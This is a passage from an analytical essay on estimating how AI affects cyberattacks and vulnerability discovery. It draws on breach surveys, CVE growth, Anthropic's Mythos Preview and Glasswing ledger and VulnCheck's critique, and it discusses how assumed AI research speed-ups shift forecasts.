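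The earlier trend doesn't show how much of the rise is new. By September, software makers had been releasing security fixes at record rates for months, but nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). The NCSC's annual review on November 3 gave much the same picture, but warned that incidents could soon rise to unprecedented levels (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). The November post may describe the start of that rise. Investigators may also have begun looking harder for AI, and these attacks are easy to notice because they generate so much suspicious activity.

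Security companies' figures come closer to the total because they include breaches whether or not the attackers used AI. In a Reuters survey, 16 of these companies reported increases of 30% to 100% (Kobie, 2026, *Security companies are turning away would-be clients because they lack the capacity*). The companies blamed AI, and some were so busy that they turned victims away. But if breaches would have risen by 20% anyway, AI accounts for 10 percentage points of the smallest increase and 80 of the largest. Two companies may also count the same victim if one turns the victim away and the other takes the case. The survey is good evidence that breaches rose, but weaker evidence of how much of the rise AI caused.

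### Recorded flaws are not attacks

The number of known software flaws has risen even more. Researchers and companies register them in a public catalog called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). Clubic, a French technology site, reported in November that the 2026 total had passed 100,000, more than twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck, which supplied the analysis, attributes most of the increase to AI.

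The catalog was already growing quickly, gaining about 29,000 flaws in 2023, 40,000 in 2024 and 48,000 in 2025. At the faster of those two yearly growth rates, 38%, it would have gained about 66,000 in 2026. It had gained at least 34,000 more than that with six weeks of the year left, so the old trend can't explain the surge. AI is the most likely cause of most of it, though organizations may also be searching harder or registering flaws they used to fix quietly.

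According to the same report, attackers exploit only about 1.4% of the flaws, and that share has barely changed. Because of the surge in flaws, a steady share means that the number exploited has roughly doubled, from about 670 (1.4% of 48,000) to 1,400 (1.4% of 100,000).

Even the number of exploited flaws doesn't measure attacks, because each flaw counts once whether attackers use it against one victim or ten thousand. Discovering a flaw can also prevent attacks, if it leads people to fix the flaw before attackers find it. A forecaster who assumes that twice as many flaws will lead to twice as many attacks ignores both problems.

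### How much of the spike came from Mythos

In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected organizations access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, a program to find and fix flaws in important software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) examines how large an advance the model was. It treats finding a flaw and exploiting it as separate skills, because an attacker needs both.

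The evidence is clearer for exploitation. Epoch combined about fifteen cybersecurity tests into an index and found that Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead. Some of the tests that some skeptics used to argue that the two models were about equally capable were run on an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview.

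Epoch counted the serious flaws that 21 notable organizations had recorded. The total was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. The timing fits the release of Mythos Preview, but Project Glasswing also offered up to $100 million in credits for using Anthropic's models. Suppose a team used to spend $1 million running an older model and found 100 flaws. If it now spends $3 million on a new model and finds 300, its count has tripled, but the new model may be no better for the money. To separate the effect of a better model from the effect of more spending, researchers would have to give both models the same budget and the same code.

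The case of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, suggests that spending matters. Its developers had reportedly already used several AI scanners, and Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Mythos Preview therefore added little to the older AI tools, though those tools may have added a lot to what people could find unaided. Curl is also one of the most thoroughly checked programs in the world, so it is a poor guide to software that hardly anyone has examined.

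Epoch concludes that Mythos Preview was a large advance in exploiting flaws, but that its advantage in finding them on a fixed budget is unclear. It raised fewer false alarms than earlier models, which saves time for people who check the results. Forecasters need to know what caused the spike in flaws found, because if it was mainly the model, the next model might cause another, but if it was mainly spending, the number of new flaws could level off when the budget does.

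### VulnCheck's review of Anthropic's list

Anthropic publishes figures on the flaws its models find and a ledger that lists some of them individually. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) argues that the results don't match Anthropic's claims. The figures in the table are from November 2, and some come from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026).

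| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that the models found | 37,966 |
| Possible flaws that outside reviewers checked | 6,376 |
| Flaws that the reviewers confirmed | 6,009 |
| Entries in the public ledger | 7,349 |
| Ledger entries marked as duplicates | 1,654 |
| Ledger entries withdrawn | 419 |
| Ledger entries marked as fixed | 217 |

VulnCheck emphasizes that Anthropic reported almost 12,000 new findings between early September and early November but only 15 more fixes. Fixes matter more than findings to people who use the software. But comparing 217 fixes with 37,966 findings is misleading, because nobody has checked most of the findings. Anthropic acknowledges in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) that human review is the bottleneck.

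The ledger's count of 217 fixes is also incomplete. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that the ledger covers only open-source software, so it omits anything that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly fix in their own products. Anthropic also updates the ledger infrequently, and VulnCheck found 442 CVE entries that credit Anthropic, more than twice as many as the fixes listed.

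The 442 flaws credited to Anthropic are about 0.5% of the 93,450 published so far in 2026. That count leaves out flaws that people found with other companies' models, or with Claude without crediting Anthropic. So Project Glasswing may have added little to the total even if AI as a whole caused most of the surge.

Attackers had exploited two of the 442 flaws. At the overall rate of 1.4%, we would expect about six. The difference could be due to chance, and many of these flaws are so recent that attackers have had little time to use them. The difference therefore does not show that AI finds less dangerous flaws than people do.

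Reviewers confirmed 94.2% of the findings they checked, but VulnCheck doubts that this rate accounts properly for duplicates and withdrawn findings. EconoTimes' figures give some reason for doubt, since the number of confirmed flaws rose by 1,433 from late August to early November, while the number reviewed rose by only 1,368. Either reviewers changed some earlier verdicts or Anthropic changed how it counts.

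The rate may also not apply to unreviewed findings. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, writes that curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 he had assessed, 19 weren't security flaws.

The duplicates may be the best clue to what would have happened without Anthropic's search. VulnCheck thinks their number is rising because other people find and fix the same flaws while Anthropic's reports are pending. If so, Anthropic's models weren't needed to find those flaws, although the other people may have used AI too. The ledger would be more useful for attribution if it recorded who else found each flaw, when, and with what tools.

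### How an assumed speed-up moves a forecast

Forecasts of future risk often depend on when AI will reach some level of capability, and that depends on how much AI speeds up AI research. Suppose a dangerous capability is six years of research away at today's pace. The capability would arrive in five years if AI makes research 1.2 times as fast, and in three if AI makes it twice as fast. An error in the estimated speed-up can therefore move the forecast date by two years, even if the forecaster is right about everything else.

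The estimates for Anthropic discussed earlier would put the overall speed-up between about 1.2 and 1.8, and Google reported no significant acceleration. Those figures compare research with AI to research without it, but "today's pace" already includes AI's help, so mixing the two baselines counts some of that help twice. If AI already makes research 1.2 times as fast, six years of work at today's pace would take 7.2 years without AI. A forecaster who expects AI's total speed-up to reach 2 should divide 7.2 by 2, which gives 3.6 years. Dividing 6 by 2 gives 3 years, which is 0.6 years too early.

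The speed-up will probably also change over time. If people work at 1.2 times today's pace in the first year and that multiple rises by 0.2 each year, six years of work at today's pace will take four years (1.2 + 1.4 + 1.6 + 1.8 = 6). If the multiple starts at 2 and rises at the same rate, the work will take 2.75 years.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, assumed that by early 2026 the leading company would make algorithmic progress 1.5 times as fast with AI as without it. The scenario treated better algorithms as about half of AI progress and more computing power as the rest, and the multiplier applied only to the algorithms. Overall progress would therefore be about 1.25 times as fast, so progress that would take six years without AI would take about 4.8. A reader who applied the 1.5 multiplier to all progress would expect it to take four.

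In December 2025, the group published a new model that put the full automation of coding about three years later than its previous model had. It attributed most of the change to assuming smaller speed-ups from AI before full automation, though the models also differed in other ways. The revision shows how much a forecast can depend on the size of these speed-ups, which companies currently estimate from staff surveys and interviews.

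### Carrying the uncertainty forward

Since nobody knows the speed-up precisely, a forecast should use a range. Using only the average speed-up can give the wrong answer. If speed-ups of 1.2 and 2 are equally likely, the six years of research will take either five years or three, for an average of four, but dividing six by the average speed-up of 1.6 gives 3.75.

Forecasters should estimate the number of attempted attacks and their chance of success separately, because the two need different evidence. In an earlier assessment of the period to 2027, the NCSC expects AI tools to give more state and non-state groups the ability to break into computer systems, which is evidence about attempts. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) provides evidence about the chance of success. It found that models completed 50% of apprentice-level cyber tasks on average, up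 from just over 10% in early 2024. AISI warns against reading the report as a forecast, since its tests don't capture everything that affects real-world impact.

Newer models have done much better. On December 1, 2026, the NCSC reported that two models had solved the hardest hacking test AISI has built, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). This is a reason to raise estimates of what AI can do against difficult targets, but it is less relevant to attacks that exploit familiar weaknesses, where attackers could already succeed without AI.

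Defenders use AI too. In a British government pilot, AI found hundreds of possible security issues in the government's own networks. The NCSC's annual review expects defenders to keep a structural advantage because they control the systems under attack. But Dave Chismon, one of the agency's chief technology officers, warned in September that attackers can currently use AI more freely than defenders can. Forecasters therefore need to estimate the effect of defenders' AI separately, as a range.

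The table starts from the 20 attacks that would have succeeded without AI and gives invented ranges for three effects. Each range has a 90% chance of containing the true value.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers' AI multiplies attempts by | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| Attackers' AI multiplies the chance of success by | 0.9 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Defenders' AI multiplies the chance of success by | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
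| Successful attacks | 15 | 32 | 67 |

The last row assumes the three effects are independent. Multiplying all the low values would give 9 attacks and multiplying all the high values would give 113, but all three effects are unlikely to be extreme in the same direction. The middle estimate is 12 attacks above the baseline. There is also about a 15% chance that AI reduces the number of successful attacks, which a forecast based only on attackers' use of AI would almost entirely miss.

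The effects may well be related. A more capable open model could widen the range by raising both the number of attempts and the chance of success, but it could also narrow the range by helping defenders. A forecaster can account for this by estimating all three effects together in specific imagined cases, such as the release of a powerful open model.

Estimating attempts and success rates separately also makes it easier to learn from mistakes. Suppose a forecaster predicts 1,500 attempts with a 3% chance of success, but there are actually 4,500 attempts with a 1% chance. The predicted total of 45 successful attacks is right, but both estimates were wrong by a factor of three. If defenses then weaken and the chance of success returns to 3%, the same 4,500 attempts will produce 135 successful attacks.
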